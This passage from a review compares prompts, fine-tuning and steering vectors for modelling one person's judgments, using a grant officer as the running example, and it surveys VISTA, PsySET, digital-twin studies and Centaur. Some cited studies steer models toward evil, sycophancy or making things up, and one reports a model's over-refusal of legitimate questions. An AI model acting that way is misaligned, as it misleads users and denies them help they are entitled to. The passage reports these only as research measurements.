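3. When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar old ones, combines their stored vectors and adds the result to the model's activations.

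*Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, refines the method by including the person's recorded response in both readings, so that only the surrounding history differs. A person's stored vectors take up less than 1 megabyte, compared with about 18 megabytes for a private adapter in the same study. Steering made the model 6% to 16% slower.

Two of the three tests, writing headlines and writing abstracts as a particular person would, are about style. The third is closer to a decision, because the model has to choose which of a website's functions to call for a person and fill in the details.

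| Method | Correct function calls |
|---|---|
| No history | 60.2% |
| Three past examples in the prompt | 84.2% |
| One adapter per person, with examples in the prompt | 83.9% |
| FleetPilot, with examples in the prompt | 85.7% |

FleetPilot keeps past examples in the prompt, so it loses one of steering's main advantages. The examples account for nearly all of the improvement over no history, and steering adds about 1.5 points to the best result from examples alone. Some of the benefit of the examples may come from showing the model what a correct call looks like. Without a shuffled-person control, we can't tell how much of the 1.5 points depends on having the right person's vectors.

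Du and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may not isolate a person's preferences, because the two histories can also differ in topic, length and factual content. Romanova and colleagues found the same problem with histories in a prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, argue that earlier per-user vectors pick up topics along with style. In their writing tests, Fints scored lower than private adapters on the main word-overlap measure in three of four tasks, although it had beaten the same kind of adapter in its creators' tests.

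*Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) deals with a preference instead of a style: how much toxic language a person will tolerate. Its vector for person *u* has a shared part and a personal part:

*v*ᵤ = *v*ₛₕₐᵣₑ𝒹 + *z*₁*b*₁ + *z*₂*b*₂ + …

The shared part is the average difference between the replies people preferred and the ones they rejected. The directions *b* are also the same for all users, but the numbers *z* come from the person's own choices between replies, with strongly felt choices counting for more. This suits someone with a short record, because the system has to learn only a few numbers about them. The drawback is that the directions must come from other people's choices.

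### How VISTA turns survey answers into a vector

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete attempt to steer a model towards an individual's values. It starts from the problem that models often fail to act on a profile in the prompt. Two members of the team, Kumar and Jurgens, ran into this problem in their study of moral dilemmas.

VISTA first rewrites each of a person's survey answers as a statement, such as "religion is important in my life". A small network reads the statements and produces 32 numbers that summarize the person's values, along with a measure of uncertainty for each. The system then adjusts the 32 numbers to fit the person's own answers more closely, with a penalty for moving far from the first estimate:

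minimize [prediction error on the person's answers + (*λ*/2) × (distance from the first estimate)²]

The penalty matters most for people who have given few answers.

A value model of this kind can fail by predicting what most people would say, regardless of the individual. To prevent this, the researchers created an artificial opposite of each training respondent by reversing all their answers to two-option questions, then trained the network to give the two respondents opposite values.

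A second network, a hypernetwork like the ones that generate adapters, turns the 32 numbers into a steering vector. The system adds this vector at layer 10 of Llama 3 8B, at every token. All the vectors have the same length, so only their direction varies from person to person. The hypernetwork learns from the training respondents' answers while the language model stays frozen. Nobody has to write contrasting texts or decide in advance what a direction means.

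### VISTA against the same answers in a prompt

Xu and colleagues tested VISTA on three datasets. The first covers 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey who were not in the training data. VISTA was given about 130 of each person's answers and predicted others. In PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans, it was given 18 of each person's beliefs about the world, such as whether the world is safe or dangerous, and predicted their opinions on medicine, science and risk. Food2D has 300 simulated diners who choose between meals according to how much they like spicy and vegetarian food. Their choices are so noisy that even a perfect model would predict only 66% of them correctly.

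For comparison, the researchers put the same answers into the same model's prompt. They also ran both methods with another person's answers.

| Correct predictions | World Values Survey | PrimeX | Food2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA, person's own answers | 64.9% | 63.3% | 61.4% |
| VISTA, average respondent's values | 63.3% | 60.9% | 50.4% |
| VISTA, another person's answers | 62.6% | 58.0% | 49.4% |
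| Prompt, person's own answers | 62.3% | 62.9% | 51.9% |
| Prompt, another person's answers | 60.4% | 60.2% | 49.4% |
| Most common answer to each question | about 73% | about 62% | about 50% |
| VISTA's value model without the language model | 78.9% | 63.2% | 62.5% |

VISTA passes the shuffled-person control on all three datasets, meaning it does better with the right person's answers than with another person's. On PrimeX, the difference is 5.3 points for VISTA and 2.6 for the prompt. On the World Values Survey, the differences are similar, at 2.3 and 1.8 points. The control somewhat overstates VISTA's benefit, because another person's vector can push the model toward wrong answers. Compared with a vector for the average respondent, the right person's vector adds only 2.4 points on PrimeX and 1.6 on the World Values Survey.

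VISTA's biggest lead over prompting, nearly ten points, is on Food2D. But the users in Food2D are artificial and have only two tastes. For this dataset, VISTA also placed 16 learned tokens before the question instead of adding a vector to the activations, so the result is not direct evidence for steering activations.

The last two rows of the table are more worrying. On the World Values Survey, the steered model does about eight points worse than always giving the most common answer to each question, while the small value model on its own does about six points better. So the value model learns a good deal about each person, but most of that is lost when the language model answers. To predict survey answers, a builder would do better to use the value model alone. The officer can't do that as easily, because something has to read the applications.

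On questions where people disagree most, VISTA barely differs from prompting. It scores 55.5% against 55.2% on the World Values Survey and 60.0% against 59.4% on PrimeX, and Xu and colleagues treat both as ties. VISTA did better when a PrimeX respondent disagreed with the majority, predicting the respondent's answer 24.4% of the time, against 18.1% for the prompted model. But these questions have only two possible answers, so VISTA still wrongly predicted the majority's answer for these respondents about three quarters of the time.

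The researchers also had the model write opinions in its own words, again using learned tokens instead of an added vector. The texts supported the person's side 1.2 points more often than texts written for the average respondent. They also sounded more natural. A model with the person's beliefs in its prompt recited those beliefs in 77.6% of its texts, compared with 0.9% for VISTA.

PrimeX also tested transfer to a new questionnaire. The network that estimates a person's values had learned only from the World Values Survey, and it worked on PrimeX without retraining. However, the researchers had to train a new hypernetwork, which turns those values into a steering vector, on other PrimeX respondents' answers.

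### What the vectors represent

Nobody chooses what VISTA's vectors mean, so Xu and colleagues looked for the main way the vectors differ between people. On the World Values Survey, the main difference was religious traditionalism. People at one end were more religious, held more traditional moral views and favored stricter limits on immigration. On PrimeX, the main difference was whether people see the world as safe or dangerous.

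They then checked whether the steered model's answers put new respondents in the right place on this scale. The unsteered model puts everyone in the same place, but with steering, the correlation between predicted and real positions was 0.73 on the World Values Survey and 0.59 on PrimeX.

These correlations are much more impressive than the accuracy scores, probably because a position on a scale combines many answers, so individual mistakes partly cancel out. A steered model could correctly show that the officer is stricter than her colleagues and still mispredict many of her verdicts.

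### Asking fewer questions

VISTA can also choose which questions to ask a new person. It estimates how much the answer to each remaining question would help predict the answers it needs, then asks the most useful one. It stops when the estimate for the best remaining question is only a small fraction of the estimate for the first question it asked.

On the World Values Survey, VISTA stopped after an average of eight questions out of 131 and kept 94% of the benefit of knowing all the answers. A standard adaptive test kept at most 42%. On PrimeX, VISTA stopped after about eight of 33 questions and kept 62.5%. The full benefit is small, as the main test shows, so these percentages show a saving in effort more clearly than a gain in accuracy. Even so, a busy officer is more likely to complete the shorter questionnaire.

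### Could the officer use it?

VISTA needs no training on the new person, but its main version learned from 3,956 other people who had answered the same survey. A foundation with five officers has no comparable data. It could reuse the network that estimates values, as the researchers did for PrimeX, but it would still need many people's grant decisions to train the hypernetwork.

The officer's values may also be a poor guide to her decisions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people's stated values predict their behavior only modestly, and they have not tested VISTA on concrete dilemmas. They suggest trying it on the moral dilemmas that Kumar and Jurgens collected, which would show whether a vector succeeds where scores in a prompt did not.

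The comparison with prompting is also limited to Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Park and colleagues found that a much stronger model did act on a detailed profile in its prompt. Steering might improve with a larger open model too, though the builder would have to train a new hypernetwork for it. Until someone compares the two methods on a larger model, VISTA's results show only that steering can match or beat prompting on a model that makes poor use of prompts.

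## How precisely each method can be controlled

Suppose the foundation loses a tenth of its budget and the grant officer becomes slightly more cautious. To update her model to match, the builder has to be able to make it more cautious, keep the change slight, and avoid making it misread applications or give nonsensical reasons. People call all three abilities "control", and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

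Each method sets the degree differently. In a description, the builder changes a word, such as "slightly" to "very". With few-shot examples, the builder changes the mix of cases, for instance by including more rejections. With fine-tuning, the builder trains for longer or stops sooner. With steering, the builder sets a number, the multiplier *α*, which looks like the most precise of the four controls. Most of the research on these controls concerns emotions and personality traits, and the findings conflict on which method works best.

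### All four methods on one model

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on four open models. Its benchmark, PsySET, tests whether a method can make a model express a personality trait or an emotion such as anger or pride. For few-shot prompting, the examples were short first-person accounts of having the emotion. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained LoRA adapters with either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. For steering, they added vectors of length one, either at two middle layers or at every layer.

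The table gives the main results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Free text" is the share of open-ended answers in which GPT-4o recognized the target emotion. "Self-report" is how often the model picked that emotion as its own in a multiple-choice question. "Word error" is how far the model's words were from the emotion in memory and word-completion tasks, so lower is better. Fluency and coherence are scored out of 5.

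| Method and setting | Free text | Self-report | Word error | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Instruction only, medium | 74.6% | 100% | 0.59 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Instruction only, high | 77.5% | 100% | 0.58 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Few-shot examples, medium | 84.6% | 100% | 0.50 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Few-shot examples, high | 87.3% | 100% | 0.51 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
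| Written description, medium | 81.4% | 100% | 0.50 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Written description, high | 84.2% | 100% | 0.50 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Vector at two layers, strength 3 | 50.3% | 85.7% | 0.58 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Vector at two layers, strength 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 0.57 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Vector at all layers, strength 0.55 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 0.58 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Vector at all layers, strength 0.80 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 0.56 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
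| DPO, 128 training steps | 57.8% | 34.0% | 0.65 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 2,048 steps | 73.5% | 46.7% | 0.56 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

Among the methods that kept the text readable, few-shot examples reached the target most often. One steering vector setting did better on free text, but the coherence of its output fell to 1.7. Supervised fine-tuning did about as well as a plain instruction on free text, but the fine-tuned model named the right emotion as its own less than half the time.

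Asking for "high" instead of "medium" intensity increased how often a reader could recognize the emotion by less than three percentage points with each kind of prompt, while raising the two-layer vector's strength from 3 to 5 increased it by 24. Banayeeanzade and colleagues conclude that prompts offer limited control over intensity and that vectors offer smoother control. These percentages are weak evidence for that, because a mildly angry letter and a furious one both count as angry.

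In a smaller but more relevant test, five of the researchers read pairs of texts that one method had produced at different settings and picked the text with more emotion. They picked the text from the higher setting most reliably when the method was steering vectors. According to GPT-4o's ratings, the effect of supervised fine-tuning also grew fairly smoothly with more training and the text stayed readable, whereas the effect of DPO was erratic.

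Few-shot examples had a different problem, which was that they overshot. When the researchers used them to make a model extraverted, nearly all its answers to a set of everyday situations scored 5 out of 5. A fairly cautious officer would not want a maximally cautious model. Examples from her own past cases may overshoot less, because they would include her mild reactions as well as her strong ones.

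### Why a second study found the opposite

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) report in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* that steering beats prompting. They argue that earlier work tried too few steering strengths and measured them in a unit that means different things at different layers. Blas and Ferrara had also worked on PsySET.

The previous section's toy example shows why the unit used to measure steering strength matters. Its cautious texts had average activations of (4, 2) and its bold texts (1, 1). Half the difference between them is (1.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 1.6. Blas and colleagues call this distance, from the midpoint between the two averages to the cautious average, one centroid unit. At a layer where activations are 100 times larger, a centroid unit is about 158 long, so steering with a vector of length one at strength 5 would cover only 3% of it. A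 builder who tried strengths up to 8 there would conclude that steering does nothing.

The researchers therefore searched each layer in whole centroid units with no upper limit. At each step the model answered questions about everyday situations, starting with "I would" and stopping after 64 tokens. One small classifier scored the trait and another scored the grammar. The search at that layer ended when the grammar began to slip. GPT-5.1 then rated the best setting for each trait, with these results:

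- Steering beat prompting on 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%.
- Prompting won on two sizes of Gemma 3.
- Steering failed on the smallest Gemma 3, so the researchers left that model out of the comparison.
- Prompting and steering together beat either one alone on all 13 remaining models.

Averaged over the 13 models, steering scored modestly higher than prompting, at about 8.6 compared with 8.3. The score runs from 2 to 10, and a model unaffected by its instructions would get 6.

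The gap is small enough that the choice of prompt matters. Blas and colleagues compared steering with Personality Prompting, or P², which gives the model a written description of the personality. In PsySET's results for emotions, a similar kind of description came second to few-shot examples, which Blas and colleagues didn't test. They searched many layers and strengths for steering but didn't search as thoroughly for a better prompt. They also seem to have compared the methods on the same questions they had used to choose the steering settings, which would favor steering.

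The two studies also disagree less than their headline results suggest. The table above covers emotions, while Blas and colleagues tested personality. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested a personality trait, extraversion, the two-layer vector matched or beat the best prompt on both of their free-text measures.

The wider search can't explain the whole disagreement either. In the table, a strength of 5 at two layers had already lowered coherence from 4.7 to 3.9, so going further would not have helped by PsySET's standard. How the vector is made may matter as much. Blas and colleagues tried six kinds of vector. On the open-ended questions, vectors made from first-person statements such as "I like to see the best in others" had the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons, while those made in the same way from yes-or-no answers about the statements did so in 1.2%. A builder steering the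 officer's model should probably start from her written reasons rather than her verdicts alone.

### Turning a prompt into a vector

A third study suggests that the usual kind of vector is too crude. In *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), the researchers ran the same answers through a model with and without a prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt had a large effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement or PSR, adjusts the strength at each token:

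*h* becomes *h* + *α* · max(0, *w*·*h* + *b*) · *z*

Here *z* is the direction, and *w* and *b* determine how strongly to push along it at the current token. In the most successful version, training adjusts all three until the steered activations match the ones the prompt produced. Training uses only answers in which the prompt worked.

To compare the methods, Heyman and Vandeputte searched for the strength at which each steering method's answers were as coherent as prompting's. They then measured how strongly the model showed three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

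| Trait expression out of 100 | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Ordinary vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Ordinary steering did much worse here, even though the researchers searched for a suitable strength. They used one layer per model and unusual traits, so the result doesn't refute Blas and colleagues. But a language model judged coherence, which is a stricter test than checking the grammar of short answers. The dispute is therefore partly about how much damage to the text a builder should accept.

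The study also covers fine-tuning. On a benchmark of 500 concepts, scored from 0 to 2, a standard LoRA adapter on Gemma 2 9B scored 0.60, prompting 1.08 and PSR 1.12. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the adapter scored 0.64, prompting 0.73 and PSR 0.87, though PSR's answers there were noticeably less relevant to the question.

PSR would let a builder turn a working prompt that describes the officer into steering with adjustable strength, but it needs a good prompt to learn from and can't represent everything a prompt can. For example, one vector might represent "divide the answer into sections", but it can't specify three sections. A single caution vector also can't encode a precise rule that a prompt could include, such as rejecting any project with overheads above 15%.

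### Hitting a chosen degree

The best evidence that steering's effect grows in proportion to its strength also comes from Blas and colleagues. They tested ten evenly spaced strengths, from zero to the best setting, for each trait and direction. In 89% of the 130 cases, a straight line explained at least 85% of the variation in the trait score, so half the strength gave roughly half the effect. The scores appear to come from the small classifier, which was trained on the same statements as the vector, so it may partly be detecting phrases that the vector tends to produce.

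Prompts can have a dial too. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues run the model once with the custom system prompt and once with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant". Before the model turns its scores for the next token into probabilities, they combine the two sets:

*z*<sub>custom</sub> + *α*(*z*<sub>custom</sub> − *z*<sub>default</sub>)

Suppose the default prompt gives an application a 50% chance of rejection and the officer's description raises it to 62%. If "approve" and "reject" are the only possible answers, *α* = 1 raises the chance to 73% and *α* = 2 to 81%. The method needs the model's scores for every token, which most closed models don't provide.

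That version strengthens the whole description at once. The method also allows a negative prompt in place of the default, so a builder could try to strengthen caution alone by contrasting two copies of the officer's profile that differ only in the line about risk.

In one test, Dong and colleagues asked models to write like someone aged 6, 12, 18 or 25 and measured how far the text's reading level was from the intended one. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen 2.5 14B missed by 3.4 school grades on average. The error fell to 2.1 grades at *α* = 1 and 1.8 at *α* = 2, which is still large.

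Another test shows that a stronger effect is not necessarily more accurate. When told to act as a student who is weak at math, the same model still solved 91% of the problems. It solved 31.5% at *α* = 1 and 11% at *α* = 2. In the study, the lowest score counts as the best, but a particular weak student might solve half of the problems.

People may also have trouble setting the strength of steering themselves. For *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), Bo, Xu and colleagues had 14 people use four versions of a chatbot for tasks such as choosing a gift or a restaurant. The participants had already rated their preferences, for instance between budget and luxury. One version responded only to what they typed. The other three added steering. One set its strength with a slider, one by asking the person a few questions comparing two answers, and one by guessing from the person's messages.

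| Version | Correlation of the chatbot's replies with stated preferences | Average error of the steering setting |
|---|---|---|
| Typing only | 0.03 | – |
| Slider | 0.46 | 28 |
| Comparison questions | 0.59 | 41 |
| Guessing from messages | 0.14 | 50 |

The errors are in points on a scale from −100 to 100. Even with the slider, 14% of people chose a setting on the opposite side of neutral from their stated preference, and many changed their minds during the task.

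The comparison with typing alone is unreliable because everyone used the typing-only version first and did a different task with each version. The 0.59 is also hard to attribute to steering, since the settings from the comparison questions had almost no correlation with what the chatbot recommended (0.04). Still, the study is a reason to fit the officer's dial to her decisions instead of asking her to choose a number.

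### What strong settings do to the answer

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to produce 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie. As they increased the steering strength, the target behavior typically became stronger and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while prompted answers averaged about 80 and 88. The averages for steered answers may include impractical steering strengths. The study mentions fine-tuning as a third method but reports no results for it.

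A grammar check would miss much of this damage, because a fluent answer can ignore the question or be false. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the sentiment, topic, reading level and toxicity of summaries written by 13 models. At strengths above about 2, the models began to invent facts that suited the steering, especially when the target was sentiment. At still higher strengths, they repeated the same words. Larger models degraded less. In the officer's case, a model steered too strongly toward caution might invent a risk that is not in the application.

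Braun and colleagues found that prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries. It gave weaker control than steering on small models and about equal control on large ones. Combining the two allowed a lower steering strength. On Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt changed sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without one. The combination gave the best balance of control and quality at moderate strengths.

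Turning up a system prompt also has drawbacks. Dong and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to act as a specialist assistant and refuse questions outside its field. Going from the ordinary prompt to *α* = 2 raised its refusals of ordinary off-topic questions from 18% to 81%, but cut the share of legitimate questions it accepted from 99% to 44%. They write that acceptance stays stable or even increases, but their own results table contradicts this. On a separate test of following instructions, all five models did best at *α* = 1 and got worse at 2.

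### From one trait to one person's decisions

A person's judgment combines many traits, and changing one may change the others. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compared models with 1,282 Norwegians on a questionnaire that scores care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For the three models that answered attentively, a short prompt describing a typical Norwegian respondent brought scores 44% to 77% closer to the Norwegian average.

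They then made a loyalty vector from a single pair of contrasting sentences. On Gemma 4, it raised loyalty by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36, but also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Reversing the vector, which should have lowered loyalty, raised it by 1.0. On two other models, all five scores became almost identical.

This was a weak version of steering, with one pair of sentences, one layer and a strength chosen on a different model. Some joint movement is also natural, since Norwegians who score high on loyalty tend to score high on authority and purity. The reversed vector brought Gemma 4 much closer to the Norwegian average, reducing its distance from 5.4 to 1.9, even though it failed to do what the researchers intended. A smaller distance from the average therefore doesn't by itself show that the researchers controlled the model.

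Steering two traits at once can work when they are fairly independent. Bo and colleagues added vectors for two preferences, Asian versus American culture and suggestions for children versus adults. Each vector mostly kept its effect, but these preferences were the least related pair among their five. VISTA instead learns a single vector for the whole person, so it can't adjust caution separately.

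Of the behaviors in Bas and Novak's study, impersonating public figures came closest to imitating a particular person, and steering did worst on it. Steering scored 51 out of 100, while prompting the same model scored 89. On personality traits, steering scored slightly higher than prompting, 91 to 88. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's tendencies but can't supply facts about a person. The officer's standards include many such facts, for example that she forgives weak budgets from small theatres. A prompt can state these facts, and a vector for caution would then adjust how the model applies them.

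Evidence on labeled decisions is similar, although it comes from questions with an accepted answer. For *Painless Activation Steering* (2025), Cui and Chen made vectors automatically from a model's mistakes. In one version, they subtracted the activations for the model's wrong answers from those for the correct answers to the same questions. They chose the layer and strength on separate validation cases. Steering alone was not consistently better than putting ten examples in the prompt, but adding it to the examples raised accuracy by about 2 to 4 points on questions about social bias and morality, and by 16 to 18 points on truthfulness and sycophancy. On a test of truthfulness, supervised fine-tuning alone improved accuracy by 9%, steering alone by 22%, and steering the fine-tuned model by 27%.

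A vector made this way from the officer's verdicts could have the same weakness as other vectors made from bare verdicts. If the model had wrongly approved more of the applications she had judged than it had wrongly rejected, the vector would mostly push the model towards rejecting applications in general.

If the model gives each application a probability of approval, the builder can more easily make it slightly stricter by raising the threshold from 50% to 55%, without changing its text or reasoning. The distance rule described earlier offers similar control, because its target is a number outside the model. Prompts, adapters and vectors are worth the trouble only if they also change *which* applications the model rejects, in the way the officer's own caution would.

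### An experiment that would settle the dispute

None of these studies compares how well the methods follow a change in one person's decisions. A suitable experiment would recruit about 25 grant officers, each with 200 past verdicts and written reasons. Each officer would judge the same 40 new applications under the normal budget, a 10% cut and a 30% cut, with some weeks between rounds. Repeating the normal round would show how much of the change was noise.

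The researchers would build every kind of model from the same record, including one that combines a description with steering and one with adjustable prompt strength. Each method would get the same number of attempts at finding good settings, with prompts searched as thoroughly as vectors, and all the tuning would use old cases. To set the degree, the researchers would show each method the officer's verdicts after the budget cut on ten of the new applications, then test it on the other 30.

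The main measure would be whether the model changes its verdict on the same applications as the officer does. The baseline would be a model that only raises its threshold for approval. Independent readers would check whether the model's reasons are relevant and free of invented facts, so that the researchers could compare the methods at equal quality, as Heyman and Vandeputte did. With 25 officers and 30 test cases each, the standard error on a method's agreement with the officers would be just under two percentage points, or somewhat more if some officers are much easier to predict than others. That would be enough to detect a difference of six or seven points, but probably not one as small as the gap between steering and prompting in Blas and colleagues' study.

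## Whether the fit survives new questions and new settings

Suppose a builder has tuned the grant officer's model until it agrees well with her on old applications that aren't in its profile. Several changes can still spoil the fit. The foundation may start funding medical research, which she has never reviewed. A colleague may spend an hour arguing with the model about one application, when the builder has tested it only on single verdicts. The company that supplies the model may replace it with a new version, or the officer may change her mind. A method that works well on unfamiliar applications may still work badly in an hour-long argument.

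### New questions for people whose answers are in the prompt

Peng and colleagues ran the most extensive test of digital twins on new questions. 1,784 people from the *Twin-2K-500* panel took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, political donations, privacy and luxury goods. Each person's twin, GPT-4.1 with all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt, answered the same questions. The researchers registered the 164 outcomes in advance, so they couldn't pick the favorable ones afterwards.

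The full profile's accuracy of 0.748 beat the 0.734 for no profile by a small but statistically significant margin. Its advantage over demographic facts alone, which scored 0.746, was not significant. The correlation across people averaged about 0.20. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, though only 97 were clearly above zero after correction for multiple tests. (Even with no profile the correlation was 0.08, because people sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.)

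The twins did little better as a group. Their average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the people's average, slightly more than the error expected from a sample of ten real people.

Switching to GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro or a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's data didn't help. The highest correlation from any setup was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. A summary about a tenth as long as the full profile did about as well.

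The twins tracked people better on questions about thinking skills and technology. They did worse on politics, and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable than another. The second weakness could matter for grant decisions, because approving a children's hospice sounds better than rejecting it.

### Why other studies report higher figures

Part of the large gap between these results and the accuracies of 85% or more in other studies comes from how accuracy is calculated. Dividing the full profile's 0.748 by the panel's 81.7% agreement with itself on earlier questions gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.92. The same calculation gives 0.90 with no profile and raises the score for random answers from 0.629 to 0.77. The conversion is rough, since people may be more or less consistent on the new questions.

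The choice of questions matters too. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey with more than 900 answers per person. On 183 questions held back from the same survey, its best setups reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation across people of 0.59, about three times the correlation in the 19 studies. A household survey asks many related questions about work, family and spending, so the answers in the profile probably reveal a good deal about the held-back ones. The questions in the 19 studies were much less related to the profile. The two projects also used different models and people, so the questions may not explain the whole gap.

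Some studies also report the correlation across questions within each person, which makes the fit look better than the correlation across people does. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found medium to large within-person correlations for twins of the *Twin-2K-500* panel. For the same twins, most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

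For the officer, another theatre application is like a question held back from the same survey, while her first medical research application is like one of the 19 new studies. The person building her model can roughly estimate how much worse it does on a new kind of application by leaving every theatre application out of the profile and then testing the model on those. Testing on a random sample of held-back cases would not show this loss.

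### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also described five patterns in the twins' errors. One of them, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins stayed too close to the model's default answers. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed from its person's by 0.252 on average, but from that of the same model with no profile by only 0.175. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since people's answers contain more random noise than a model's. Park and colleagues used a stronger model and interviews that covered some of the questions, and found that a rich profile did bring the model's answers closer to the person's than to its own defaults.

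The twins were even closer, at 0.132, to a model that knew only the person's demographic facts. Peng and colleagues call this stereotyping. The other 500 or so answers moved the twins in the right direction, since the correlations rose, but not far.

Accuracy also differed between groups, a distortion the researchers call representation bias. It was higher for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. An officer with unusual opinions should therefore expect her twin to be less accurate than her colleagues' twins.

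The researchers list several ideological biases in the twins' answers. These answers expressed more trust in other people, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, less discomfort with targeted advertising, and more support for paying taxes for healthcare than their humans' answers did.

The remaining distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins correctly answered factual questions that people got wrong, and they didn't show some common human biases. For example, they showed no tendency to stick with a preselected option in a new test of that bias, but they showed a strong one in a classic version, probably because the model had learned about the experiment in training. A twin's results on famous experiments may therefore reflect what the model has read.

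Errors about individuals can cancel out over a group. Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about how they do their jobs, built an agent from each interview, and compared the agents' opinions of new AI product ideas with the workers' own in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*. They describe the agents as "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise", meaning that the spread of opinions roughly matched but each agent's opinions did not match those of the worker it was built from. That may be good enough for screening product ideas, but the officer would get a model that rejects as many applications as a typical panel does without rejecting the ones she would.

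The profile may also differ in kind from the questions. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a personality questionnaire as each person would. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and more posts did not steadily reduce the error. The models did best on people with average scores and often placed people with extreme scores near the middle. When the researchers supplied the person's real trait scores instead, GPT-4 turned them into fairly consistent answers. The weak step therefore seems to be inferring traits from writing, and a builder who has the officer's emails but few of her verdicts would depend on that step.

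### Centaur and its smaller versions

Fine-tuned models also lose accuracy when a task is unlike their training data. The best-studied case is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from their session so far. Its weights therefore encode what people have in common, and the prompt supplies the information about the individual. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the specialized models that psychologists had built for particular experiments, and it also worked on some new tasks.

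In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller versions, the largest with 14 billion weights, and tested them on new people in familiar experiments and on 18 experiments outside the training data. The table gives the average loss, which is −log *P* of the person's actual choice, so lower is better. A loss of 0.51 means the model typically gave that choice a probability of about 60%.

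| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Best of eight comparable fine-tuned models | 0.509 | 0.788 |
| Worst of the eight | 0.537 | 1.033 |
| Fine-tuned models that beat untuned Qwen3 14B | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Size hardly mattered on familiar experiments, where even a model with 0.6 billion weights matched Centaur if its adapter was large enough. On new experiments the models' performance differed widely, and eleven of the fourteen fine-tuned models did worse than a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. That comparison partly reflects size, since all but one of the fine-tuned models were smaller than the untuned one. But it shows that a test on familiar cases can fail to distinguish a model that will transfer from one that won't. A builder who compared two models on the officer's theatre applications might see no reason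 to pay for the larger one.

Critics have asked whether Centaur uses the task at all. Two teams found that it kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or cut the prompt down to the person's past choices. If a model of the officer had this flaw, it might predict her next verdict from her last few and ignore the application. Each team had tested only four experiments, so Oh and Gobet ran a broader check on their own models. They replaced the details of what people saw and what feedback they got with placeholders. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so past choices alone can't explain their success.

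Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to the suggestion that Centaur works as a human mind does. They argue that Centaur learned to reproduce people's choices, so its success in doing so shows nothing about how it arrives at them. They also tested other language models on the two-step task, a standard experiment in which people make two linked choices to earn a reward. Given only a description of how the task works, these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did in some comparisons.

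This objection matters less to someone who only wants correct predictions about familiar applications, and more when the applications change. If a model reaches the officer's verdicts in a different way than she does, there is less reason to expect them to agree in a field neither has seen. Peng and colleagues found no sign that training on human choices helps a twin with new questions. Their twins did worse when built on Centaur, which was trained on such choices, than on GPT-4.1, though the cause may be Centaur's older Llama base or the format of the study's questions.

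### Learning from the prompt and learning from weights

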